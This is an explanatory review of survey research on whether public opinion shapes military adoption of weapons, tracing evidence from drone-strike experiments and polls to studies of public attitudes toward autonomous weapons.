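# Does public opinion constrain military adoption of new weapons? The drone precedent

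## Do weapons that spare soldiers win public support?

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft. A human pilot flies each one remotely, often from thousands of miles away, and decides when to fire. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United States flew Predator drones over the Balkans for surveillance from 1995, and later armed them because cruise missiles took too long to reach targets that might move. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, date the first targeted killing attempt with a Predator to 7 October 2001, when the Taliban leader Mullah Omar escaped a strike in Afghanistan. By 2010 the United States was carrying out about 120 drone strikes a year in Pakistan alone, and US polls showed majority support for them.

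Such approval could affect a military's use of a weapon, meaning the decision to fire it in a particular strike or war, without affecting adoption, meaning the decision to develop, buy or field it. People can object to a drone strike without having any view about the drone itself. Most research on drones is about use, so any conclusion about adoption also requires assuming that officials look ahead and prefer weapons the public will let them use.

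Public opinion could play three roles in the decision to adopt a weapon. It can block, by stopping, delaying or limiting a weapon that officials would otherwise have adopted or used more freely. It can permit, when people approve or pay no attention and officials do what they already wanted. Or it can push, when voters prefer a way of fighting and politicians supply the equipment for it. A poll showing 60 percent in favour of drone strikes is consistent with both permission and a push, and distinguishing them requires knowing why people approve.

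Survey experiments are the main tool for answering this question. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different wordings or scenarios and compare their answers. The difference between a group that received some information and a group that did not is called the treatment effect. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, party and temperament, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the text. An ordinary poll cannot isolate the effect of information in this way, because people who like drones may simply like military action. One weakness of survey experiments is that they measure reactions to information that many people would never come across outside the survey. Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* also cautions that people may react differently to real operations than to hypothetical ones. Readers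 may also infer more from a text than its author intended, which mattered a good deal in the research on drones.

### From casualties to equipment

The usual explanation for the political appeal of drones starts from casualty aversion, meaning that public support for a war tends to fall as a country's own military deaths, actual or expected, rise. The classic evidence comes from John Mueller, who found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped sharply with the early losses, but that each further decline took more deaths.

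Leaders who expect casualties to reduce public support may avoid a war, or fight it in a way that keeps soldiers out of reach, as NATO did over Kosovo in 1999 when it sent no ground troops into combat. A weapon that removes soldiers from danger therefore has political as well as military value. Walsh and Schulzke recount a rough comparison from Bosnia in 1995. After enemy fire brought down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, his six days of evading capture became a major media event. A Predator drone that went down over Bosnia that August attracted far less attention.

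Critics of drones worry that leaders will go to war more readily if doing so no longer loses them support at home. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, argued that politicians who never have to send a letter of condolence stop treating war and peace as weighty matters. Barack Obama conceded in a May 2013 speech that the precision and secrecy of drone strikes could shield the government from the scrutiny that a troop deployment invites.

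Researchers disagree about how much casualties reduce public support for military action, which is the first step in this argument. James Burk found that Americans became more willing to fight after the bombing of the Marine barracks in Lebanon, and that support for the Somalia mission had fallen before the battle that killed eighteen soldiers and supposedly ended that support. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler accept that casualties matter but give more weight to whether people expect to win. They also observe that policymakers widely believe the public is "casualty phobic". If that belief is exaggerated, public opinion could still shape adoption, but officials would be buying weapons to meet a stronger demand than voters actually have.

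Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), gives voters a more active role. He considers how war exposes the voter in the middle of the income distribution to death and taxes. An army that relies on large numbers of soldiers, especially conscripts, spreads the risk of death widely. An army that relies on expensive equipment needs fewer people and more money, which comes disproportionately from the rich. If the middle voter earns 60 percent of the mean income and everyone pays the same tax rate, this voter pays 60 cents for every dollar that a weapons programme costs per head, and less if the rich pay a higher rate. The further the middle income falls below the mean, the less this voter pays. Voters should therefore favour replacing soldiers with machines, and should then be readier to use force because others bear most of the cost, a problem economists call moral hazard.

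On this account, public opinion drives military technology instead of restraining it. Caverley supports the argument with statistical work on public opinion and historical cases, including Victorian Britain and the American war in Vietnam. A related paper, *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, draws on opinion data from several democracies and from Israel. One contributor to ISSF's scholarly roundtable on the book replied that autocrats can push the burdens of war onto the poor and so probably remain more aggressive than any democracy. That objection concerns which governments fight more and does not challenge the claim about what democratic voters want to buy. But the theory is about whole force structures, and it does not show that voters asked for drones in particular.

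### What the drone experiments found

Both arguments imply that Americans should back an attack more strongly when no American can die in it. To test this, Walsh and Schulzke had respondents in their central experiment read a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The story varied only in whether the United States planned to attack with missiles from drones, bombs from crewed aircraft, or paratroopers. The researchers chose Yemen because it was a plausible target that most Americans knew little about. They ran the study on a representative sample of 1,000 adults recruited by the polling firm YouGov, and again on 1,202 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

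Drones drew modestly more support than ground troops. When the story mentioned paratroopers instead of drones, the odds of a more favourable answer were 28 percent lower in the representative sample and 35 to 37 percent lower in the online sample, with party, age and other characteristics held constant. There was no statistically reliable difference between drones and crewed aircraft in either sample, which is evidence against the idea that removing the pilot wins support. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that after decades of American air superiority, the public regards all air attack as fairly safe.

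Readers of the paratrooper story expected many more American casualties than readers of the drone story, but the two groups hardly differed in their expectations of success or civilian deaths. That pattern fits casualty aversion. However, the drone story said that no American personnel would be at risk, which weakens the evidence because people may just have repeated what they had read.

A second design, a conjoint experiment, avoided the problem. Respondents in such an experiment choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers compare the influence of each feature. Another 1,000 Americans each made five choices between pairs of attacks, with no mention of military casualties. Attacks by ground troops were again less popular than drone attacks, while attacks by crewed aircraft were again about as popular as drone attacks. But a high risk of civilian deaths, or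 a better chance of success, affected people's choices more than whether the attack used ground troops or drones.

Walsh and Schulzke also varied the mission's purpose across twelve versions of the Yemen story. Using ground troops instead of drones cut the probability of agreeing with the attack by 15 to 20 percentage points when the aim was to protect an ally's government, restrain a hostile state or stop atrocities. The drop was about half as large for counterterrorism. Drones therefore added the most support where Americans saw less at stake, which is the kind of war the critics had in mind. Even so, support for sending ground troops against terrorists was higher than support for sending drones for any of the other purposes.

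In a further experiment, the availability of alternatives reduced support for drone strikes almost as much as for ground troops. Respondents read about a plan to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge, and half of them learned that there were good alternatives to an American attack, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers. This information lowered support by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in each case. The result is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' fear, that drones make force seem to have no drawbacks, because people who believed that would have had no reason to prefer the alternatives.

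### The trouble with the word "drones"

Even the modest advantage of drones over ground troops may not be due to the weapon alone, because people reading different versions of the Yemen story may imagine different missions. Those who learn that the United States will send drones may reason that the area must be too dangerous for soldiers, while those who learn that paratroopers are going in may picture a larger operation, or the beginning of a long one. Nobody can say how much of the gap in support is due to the weapon. Methodologists call the missing condition information equivalence, which means that the versions of a story should differ in readers' minds only in the feature under study.

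McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, tested this weakness by repeating the design in three survey experiments. This time, both groups read that drones and ground troops were available, and that the choice between them had depended on the weather. This explanation gave no hint of how dangerous or important the mission was. With it, support for the attack no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

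This seriously weakens the original claim. A drone keeps its pilot safe whatever the reason for choosing it, so if people were responding only to the lack of risk to soldiers, the gap should have remained when the story changed. Its disappearance suggests that much of it came from what readers had inferred about the mission.

The finding of no difference leaves some doubt, because it cannot exclude a small effect and the original effect was small. The conjoint experiment gave the target, objective, chance of success and risk to civilians for every attack, which should have prevented many unintended inferences, and attacks by ground troops still got less support. But the descriptions omitted how dangerous the location was for soldiers. The experiments in *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation that varied the amount and type of risk, also found a difference. People saw drones as less risky than ground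 forces and gave more support to military action as a result.

Governments choose drones for reasons, and citizens may guess at those reasons when they hear about a strike. The earlier experiments may therefore describe fairly well how Americans react to an announced drone strike, but they no longer establish that sparing soldiers causes the reaction. A theory of adoption needs evidence of that cause. An official who bought a new weapon because it was safer for troops could not count on a lasting gain in public support.

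### Precision and the price of civilian deaths

The same technology can also make force harder to defend. In 2012 Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and gave them versions of a planned strike on camps in Yemen (design summarised in Wakeman 2012, *Public Opinion on the Use of Force*). The baseline was a drone strike likely to succeed, with no deaths among American troops or civilians. The other versions described a raid with about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, or one that would kill civilians. Civilian deaths appeared to reduce support most. Sarah Kreps's 2014 experiment on drone strikes also found a steep drop in support when the question mentioned civilian deaths, and Johns and Davies found that higher civilian death tolls lowered support for force in every scenario they tested.

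Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, proposed a reason why civilian deaths might especially damage public support for drones. People judge an outcome against what they expected. Those who hear that a weapon can watch a target for hours and hit a single building will expect civilians to survive. When civilians die anyway, people can easily imagine that someone could have called off the strike.

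To test this, Walsh had respondents read about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. Some learned that civilians had made up 3 percent of those killed in similar precise strikes, by drone or by crewed aircraft. Others read about less accurate bombing, in which civilians had made up 35 or 50 percent of those killed. Everyone then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians. Satisfaction with the plan fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among people who had read about the precise drone, but hardly changed among those who had read about less accurate bombing.

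Satisfaction fell almost as far, by 0.59 points, when a crewed aircraft made the precise strike, so most of the effect came from precision, not from the absence of a pilot. The drone group did favour higher compensation for victims' families. Precision had also made the plan more popular in the first place. Civilian deaths therefore reduced support more for a precise weapon than for a crude one, but the experiment does not show that the precise weapon ended up less popular.

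People also seem to expect officials to use the precision of drones to avoid killing civilians. Walsh and Schulzke varied whether a planned drone strike respected distinction, the rule of war that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects. Support fell when the attackers could not be sure that all the victims would be combatants, and this uncertainty affected support more than whether the target group threatened the United States itself. Precision therefore helps a government politically as long as its strikes are precise in practice.

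### Reactions to the kind of weapon

All of these experiments treat weapons in terms of who dies and whether the attack works. People may also care about the type of weapon. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tried to separate the effect of weapon type from that of its consequences with a conjoint experiment on 1,046 Americans in January 2023. Respondents judged strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. The experiment randomly assigned each strike one of six weapon types, a 95 or 65 percent chance of success, and a death toll of "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people.

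The death toll had the largest effect, as the drone research suggests it would, although these deaths were of people at the target, not American soldiers. The type of weapon still mattered when death toll and effectiveness were held constant. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. When choosing between a nuclear strike that would probably succeed and a non-nuclear strike with poorer odds, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. Allison and colleagues conclude that a category such as "nuclear" works as a mental shortcut that carries moral judgments.

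The objection about information equivalence applies here too. Readers may not believe that a nuclear strike would kill only "some" people, or may think of fallout and retaliation, which the scenario did not rule out. Part of the apparent aversion to the category could therefore come from the consequences people expect. This distinction may matter less to a government deciding what to buy than to a theorist, since a weapon with a bad reputation is a liability either way. The list of six included neither drones nor autonomous weapons. Americans in the earlier experiments judged drones much as they judged crewed aircraft, so remote control alone does not seem to have given drones a bad reputation, but people could judge a machine that picks its own targets differently.

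## How firm was American support for drone strikes?

Pollsters began asking Americans about drone strikes only in 2011, ten years after the first strike. Most people approved, and journalists treated the matter as settled. A 2013 Washington Post column was titled "The American Public Loves Drones". In *U.S. Public Opinion on Drone Strikes*, Zenko averaged the polls up to March 2013 and put support for killing suspected terrorists at 65 percent.

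Nearly all the pollsters described the targets as terrorists or something similar. Pew asked about "extremists", NBC and the Wall Street Journal about suspected members of al-Qaeda, and the Economist and YouGov about "high-level terrorism suspects". Respondents therefore did not have to consider whether the people killed really were terrorists, or who else had been nearby. Davis and Newport's *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad* reports that in Gallup's March 2013 poll, support fell from 65 percent to 41 percent if the suspects abroad were American citizens, and to 25 percent for strikes on suspects living in the United States.

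In his dissertation, *Morality as Causality*, Davis (2019), a former drone crew member, disputes that support was ever "high". In the polls he collected, average support fell from about 68 percent before 2013 to 57 percent after it, while opposition rose from 21 to 32 percent. Changes in the questions may explain some of that decline. In 2011, 68 percent of people told Pew that the increased use of drones was "a good thing". From April 2012 to May 2015, Pew instead asked whether people approved of the strikes, and approval moved between 52 and 62 percent with no steady direction.

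It is also doubtful that these polls measured opinion about drones in particular. Davis asked a group of 98 students how strongly they opposed various ways of attacking terrorists abroad, on a six-point scale. Opposition averaged 3.00 for drones, 3.12 for crewed aircraft and 3.33 for large ground forces, and none of the differences from drones was statistically significant. *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a survey by the think tank Center for a New American Security, did find a preference for drones when respondents had to choose an aircraft. The preference was strongest when enemy air defences threatened the crew, with 58 percent choosing drones, compared with 23 percent when the crew faced little danger. But many respondents would accept either type of aircraft, or neither type. A government could learn from the ordinary polls that voters wanted terrorists attacked, but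 not much about which weapons it should buy.

Many Americans who approved of drone strikes also worried about civilians. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 53 percent were very concerned that the strikes endangered civilian lives, and another 28 percent were somewhat concerned. Only 31 percent were very concerned about legality. Because 56 percent approved of the strikes in the same survey, at least 37 percent of respondents must have both approved and been at least somewhat concerned about civilians.

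### Kreps's experiment

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, suspected that pollsters had built the government's account of the programme into their questions. She tested this in 2014 with an online sample from Mechanical Turk. She varied what respondents read about the laws of war and about legal authorization, with three versions of each and nine combinations in all. On the laws of war, they read nothing, a text raising doubts about distinction (the rule that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians), or a text about proportionality (the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage). On legal authorization, they read nothing, a statement that strikes might violate domestic law, or a statement that they might violate international law.

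The distinction text described the government's definition of "terrorist" as broad enough to include people who merely behaved like terrorists, for example by meeting with community elders. The proportionality text described strikes as having "often caused a number of civilian casualties". Kreps reported on the political science site Good Authority that support was about 52 percent in the control group, 29 percent among those who read the distinction text and 27 percent among those who read the proportionality text. Doubts about legal authorization also lowered support, but not by a statistically significant amount.

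She concluded that polls helped to keep the policy in place. Leaders use them to gauge the national mood and the media report them as news, so when a question leaves out civilian deaths, the resulting majority discourages anyone from challenging the strikes. The experiment supports her claim about wording, but it cannot show how leaders respond to public opinion.

The drop is also hard to interpret because both texts about the laws of war ended by suggesting that there might be more civilian deaths than reports acknowledged. Some respondents may have been reacting to the hint of concealment as well as to the deaths. That could help explain why Kreps's respondents turned against the strikes, while so many people in Pew's surveys worried about civilians but still approved.

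### Dunlap's objections

Charles Dunlap, a law professor and retired Air Force general, criticized the study in Just Security's *Casualties and Polls*. He doubted that Mechanical Turk workers who chose to take the survey resembled the average American. Kreps had tried to correct the sample by weighting it to match party affiliation in a 2008 election study. Dunlap objected that this weighting assumed the country was 59 percent Democratic and 25 percent Republican, when Pew's 2014 figures were 48 and 39 percent.

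Kreps and her co-author Geoffrey Wallace replied in *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes*, published in Just Security. They accepted that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal. But they wrote that they were interested in treatment effects, not the overall level of support, and earlier comparisons had found that such samples produce roughly the same treatment effects as representative ones. They also repeated the analysis with Dunlap's preferred party figures and got similar results.

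This reply answers the criticism of the party weights and most of the criticism of the sampling. A liberal sample could still exaggerate the effect if liberals react more strongly to civilian deaths, and there is some sign that they do. When CNAS described a high risk to civilians, 42 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans wanted no air strike at all. Weighting by party corrects for that only if the Republicans who take online surveys resemble other Republicans. And if the study is about treatment effects and not levels of support, its striking figures of 27 and 29 percent are not estimates of what an informed American public would think.

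Dunlap objected mainly to the texts. He argued that the word "often" was wrong by 2014. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a source hostile to drones that Kreps herself used, had counted at most two civilian deaths in 25 strikes in Pakistan that year. He also found the example of the elders absurd as an account of how the government chose its targets. Kreps and Wallace replied that, by even the lowest of the main estimates, civilians made up about 7 percent of those killed between 2002 and 2014. They added that the United States had undoubtedly carried out "signature strikes", which target people for their behaviour and associations rather than their identity.

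Each side is partly right. Seven percent of deaths over twelve years is consistent with many strikes having killed civilians, but it is not evidence against Dunlap's point about 2014, and Kreps and Wallace conceded that the rate had declined. The word "often" fairly described what critics alleged, but not the strikes at the time of the survey.

Dunlap also pointed out that no group read about lawful strikes that rarely killed civilians, a description he considered closer to reality. He concluded instead that people who are misinformed about the facts or the law will support drone strikes less. Kreps showed that one-sided criticism lowers support, a useful finding because ordinary polls were one-sided in the other direction. But Dunlap's objection holds, because she did not show what people would think after hearing an accurate account or both sides of the argument.

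### Who criticises, and on what grounds

A second experiment partly fills that gap. In September 2013, Kreps and Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Some read a defence of drone strikes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. Others read criticism from the United Nations or a human rights organisation such as Human Rights Watch. Each argument concerned military effectiveness, the sovereignty of the countries attacked, or the protection of civilians. A comparison group read no argument.

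*International law and US public support for drone strikes*, published by OpenGlobalRights, reports that criticism of the strikes on either legal ground, sovereignty or civilian protection, lowered approval by 6 to 8 percentage points. Criticism of their effectiveness lowered it by about half as much. Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, present this as evidence that international law can matter to the public even on national security. The Joint Chiefs' arguments in favour of the strikes made little difference.

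The effect in the representative sample was in the same direction as the 2014 result but only about a third as large. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because respondents in one read a flat statement about civilian deaths, while those in the other read an accusation from a named critic, which they could discount. Still, a drop of 6 to 8 points would have left Americans more evenly divided rather than heavily opposed.

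Dunlap expected support to rise if people understood that the strikes were lawful. Respondents were told roughly that by the Joint Chiefs, but few changed their minds, probably because they already believed it. In a talk summarised in the Strauss Center's *Drones and Democratic Accountability*, Kreps reported that people's views already included baseline assumptions about drones. If so, the control group in the 2014 study was already imagining something like the lawful, precise strikes that Dunlap wanted described.

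Kreps and Wallace found that the public considered the government more credible on drones than its outside critics, yet the critics changed opinion more. The familiarity of the government's message helps to explain this, because people can trust a speaker and still learn nothing from a message they have heard many times. Dunlap questioned how much the government had dominated the debate. In their newspaper analysis, Kreps and Wallace counted a government "voice" whenever a phrase such as "Defense Department" appeared in an article, although officials could seldom discuss the strikes in detail. This is a reasonable criticism of the newspaper count, but it does not affect the experiment.

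Later work also casts doubt on the 2014 finding that legal authorization hardly mattered. In the second experiment, the criticism about sovereignty, which concerned authorization, lowered support. In the CNAS survey, telling people that legal opinion was divided, whether on domestic or international law, made them more likely to prefer no strike at all, by drone or by crewed aircraft. *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (Hanchett 2022) reports on a Cornell survey, with Kreps among the researchers, in which approval from bodies such as the United Nations raised support for strikes. The 2014 wording may have been too vague to worry respondents, who read only that strikes "may be a violation" and were not told who made the charge.

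### Why approval held up

Although support seemed sensitive to criticism, most Americans still backed drone strikes after bad news in 2015. That January, an American drone strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, and Obama apologised publicly in April. Associated Press (2015) polled Americans within days of the apology and found 60 percent in favour of using drones against terrorists and 13 percent opposed. In May, the Pew Research Center's *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* reported 58 percent approval, up from 52 percent the previous July, although 48 percent were very concerned about civilian lives.

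The Associated Press also asked whether strikes were acceptable if they put innocent Americans at risk, and 47 percent thought so. *New Poll*, by the legal scholar Ryan Goodman in Just Security, reports that 36 percent of all Americans both favoured strikes and accepted this risk, which is 60 percent of supporters. Goodman had first misread the data as showing that only 36 percent of supporters accepted it. The risk to Americans therefore reduced support, but most supporters still found strikes acceptable, even with a recent example of that risk in the news.

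One explanation is that many people were paying little attention. Gallup found in March 2013 that 49 percent of Americans were following the news about drones closely, compared with an average of 61 percent for more than 200 other news events. In the CNAS survey, 54 percent could not identify the Predator as an armed, uncrewed aircraft. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because in Gallup's data the people who followed the news closely were more likely to support the strikes. This was partly because inattentive people more often had no opinion, and because Republicans, who supported the strikes most, also followed the news more.

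The news coverage that attentive people read may matter more. Davis examined 1,286 articles in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal and found that they described the dead much more often as legitimate targets than as innocent victims. Just Security cites research showing that American media emphasized civilian casualties from drones far less than foreign media did. Many people may therefore never have encountered the critics' arguments outside an experiment, and those who did could forget them or hear a rebuttal.

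The parties gave Americans little reason to think hard about drone strikes. Kreps and Wallace describe drones as a rare subject on which Republican and Democratic politicians largely agreed. The best-known protest, a 13-hour Senate speech by the Republican Rand Paul in March 2013, concerned strikes on American citizens inside the United States. Two weeks later, 79 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats still backed strikes on suspected terrorists abroad, which a Democratic president was ordering.

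### The generals' opinion

People who know little about a military question also take guidance from senior officers. Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, surveyed 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012 about possible uses of force abroad. They told some respondents that military leaders favoured the action and others that the leaders opposed it, and told the rest nothing about the leaders' views. Opposition from officers cut support by 7 percentage points, while their endorsement added 3, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013). The effect was strongest among Republicans.

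Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found the same asymmetry across nearly 12,000 interviews. Their analysis suggests that officers influence opinion mainly by changing how legitimate a mission seems, and less by changing whether people expect it to succeed. This fits the Joint Chiefs' weak effect on support for drone strikes. People may assume that the military favours what the government is already doing, so they learn little from an endorsement but are surprised by open dissent. If so, officers helped sustain approval of drone strikes largely by not objecting.

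Some Americans would go further and let senior officers decide. In June 2019, Ronald Krebs and his colleagues surveyed 1,921 Americans to measure deference, meaning willingness to put the military's judgment ahead of one's own or the elected leader's. Nearly 40 percent thought the president should approve a mission that senior officers supported, even if the president did not think it worthwhile. Just over half thought the president should reject a mission that senior officers opposed, whatever the president's own view.

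These answers depended heavily on who was president. With Donald Trump in office, 58 percent of Democrats wanted the officers' objections to prevail, compared with 40 percent of Republicans, even though Republicans trusted the military more. In 2013, under Obama, 34 percent of Republicans but only 9 percent of Democrats said that a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. By 2019, under Trump, 11 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats said so. Much of the apparent respect for military expertise was therefore a wish to restrain the other party's president.

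That explanation also has limits. In *More Deferential but Also More Political*, Krebs and Ralston (2021) repeated questions from a survey of 1998 and 1999. The share of Americans who thought that civilians should have the final say on using force had fallen from 53 to 43 percent. The share of Republicans who thought it proper for the military to advocate its policies in public had dropped from nearly 90 percent to 69 percent, although Krebs and Ralston had expected Republicans to welcome outspoken officers again once a Democrat was president. They acknowledged that their prediction was wrong and attributed the drop to attacks on senior officers by Trump and other Republicans.

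These studies all cover opinions about missions, specifically whether to send forces and who should decide. None tests whether people would accept a weapon because generals recommended it. They plausibly would, since choosing equipment looks more like a technical matter than choosing a war. The 2019 survey provides slight evidence against complete trust. It covered how closely civilians should oversee nine military matters, including weapons development, and in general more people wanted close oversight than light.

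Apart from the Joint Chiefs' defence of drone strikes, the closest thing to a test of a weapon is a survey of 3,000 Americans that James Ron, Howard Lavine and Shannon Golden describe in OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians*. Almost two-thirds of the general sample agreed that the United States should not use air strikes if that meant killing innocent civilians, compared with only 26 percent of people who had voted for Trump in the 2016 primaries. Those Trump voters became 12 percent more likely to oppose such strikes when told that military leaders argued against them. Citing human rights organisations moved them by only 4 percent.

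Military leaders could thus turn some of the most committed supporters of air strikes against strikes that kill civilians, which outside critics could hardly do. But the question did not cover whether the military should own the aircraft, and the researchers published the result in 2019, before the Republican attacks on the generals that Krebs and Ralston describe.

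## Does the public judge autonomous weapons as it judged drones?

Most Americans approved of drone strikes when pollsters first asked about them, but most opposed autonomous weapons from the start. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov and found that 55 percent opposed such weapons and 26 percent supported them, as she reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*

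Opposition was also common abroad. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which reports a 2018 poll, found 22 percent in favour overall. In the United States, 52 percent were opposed and 24 percent in favour, while in India supporters outnumbered opponents by 50 to 37 percent. The question stated that humans select the targets of present-day drones, so respondents were judging the feature that separates autonomous weapons from drones. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban, presented the poll as a sign that the public increasingly expected governments to act.

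Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Opponents most often wrote that a machine could not match a human's judgment of a situation. Supporters most often mentioned protecting American troops, as casualty aversion would predict. Good Authority reports that few supporters expressed any concern for foreign civilians. The label "killer robots" does not seem to have created the opposition. Half the sample read about "lethal robots" and half read about weapons in dry military language, and their answers hardly differed.

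Opposition was stronger among people with military ties, and strongest among troops on active duty, although a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many of them. Their views could influence others, because some people who rejected a ban said the military should make such decisions. Americans inclined to defer to senior officers heard little dissent from them about drone strikes, but might hear more dissent about autonomous weapons.

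### Do prompts reveal opinion or manufacture it?

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016) tested how firm this opposition was. Without any prompt, 48 percent of American respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Opposition was weaker among people who first read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offended the public conscience.

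The phrase "public conscience" comes from the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war. Under the clause, people in situations that treaties don't cover remain protected by principles that derive partly from the public conscience. Human Rights Watch had used the clause to argue for a ban, and Carpenter had run her survey to find out whether the public felt the revulsion that campaigners described.

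Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She thought researchers should ask a plain question and then let people explain themselves. She also objected that Horowitz's prompts gave people only reasons to favour the weapons and didn't mention malfunctions or dead civilians, although her own respondents had raised such worries. In her view, Horowitz had measured when people will set aside a moral objection for practical reasons, and his results did not show that they lack one.

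Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that no survey question is neutral. Someone who dislikes all weapons will object to autonomous ones even if autonomy isn't the problem. Most people also know little about the subject and will form their views while officials and campaigners argue about it, so prompts that resemble those arguments can show how opinion might change. He noted that some respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He did not describe them as less effective, since people already opposed them and he expected that description to increase the opposition.

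Carpenter's argument is stronger on the legal question. A clause about conscience concerns what people think is wrong, and a person who accepts a weapon after reading that it saves American soldiers may still think it wrong. Horowitz's method is more useful for predicting politics, since a government that wants autonomous weapons will say that they protect troops. But opponents will respond, and an experiment that presents only one side cannot show where opinion would settle. Kreps's 2014 drone experiment was also one-sided, since its texts contained only criticism, yet Carpenter cited it with approval.

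She also observed that half of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed after the prompts. That figure is hard to reconcile with opposition falling from 48 percent, unless it includes people who read that the weapons were no more effective.

### Wrong in themselves, or wrong because they make mistakes?

The dispute did not settle why people object to autonomous weapons. Their opposition may be principled, meaning they think the weapons are wrong however well they perform, or outcome-based, meaning it depends on what the weapons are likely to do and could disappear if they performed better.

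Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, separated this distinction from the question of whether people hold their views as moral convictions. The two often go together in public debate, but need not. Someone who objects because a machine might kill children holds a moral conviction about an outcome, and could change sides without inconsistency if the machine killed fewer children than human soldiers do. An earlier version of the study (Horowitz and Maxey 2020) called this reaction "moral outcome" and distinguished it from "moral instinct". In two national surveys of Americans, they found that moral conviction was widespread, but that opponents had different reasons and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Moral language in a poll is therefore weak evidence that opposition will last.

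Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the effect of civilian risk directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander planned to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and could use either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone whose computer program chose it. When told nothing about errors, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

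Other groups read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the risk was equal, the odds of preferring the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make the mistake, the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7 percent, these ratios imply that about six in ten people in this group chose the autonomous drone. A much larger safety advantage did not raise support further by a statistically reliable amount. A substantial minority still preferred the human pilot despite reading that this put more civilians at risk, either on principle or because they did not believe the numbers.

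The shift was so large partly because people had assumed that the autonomous drone was more likely to hit the wrong target. In a separate sample of 300 Americans, the average estimate of that risk was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so expectations about error do not fully explain the preference.

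Two objections prominent among philosophers and lawyers had less influence. Most people in another sample thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. Yet in the main experiment, support did not rise when the story said that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings. Critics also argue that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. In this respect, 71 percent saw no difference between the two drones, although 41 percent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. *Algorithmic Aversion?* therefore provides evidence of some principled opposition, though few respondents expressed it in terms of dignity.

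Boko Haram is an unsympathetic enemy, and a scenario about terrorists might inflate approval. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over Metal*, therefore varied the enemy as well as the risk of error in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, and responses did not differ significantly between a terrorist group and an aggressive state. Sensitivity to error is therefore not limited to Americans or to counterterrorism, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

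### If other countries build them first

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. This question was directly about adoption, whereas most drone polls were about strikes. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports that 48 percent were opposed and 39 percent in favour. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent opposed. Strong support roughly doubled to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

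Support of 39 percent is far higher than the 7 percent who chose the autonomous drone in the Nigerian scenario, but the two results are compatible. People can prefer a human pilot when one is available and still want their country to have autonomous weapons, particularly if an enemy might have them.

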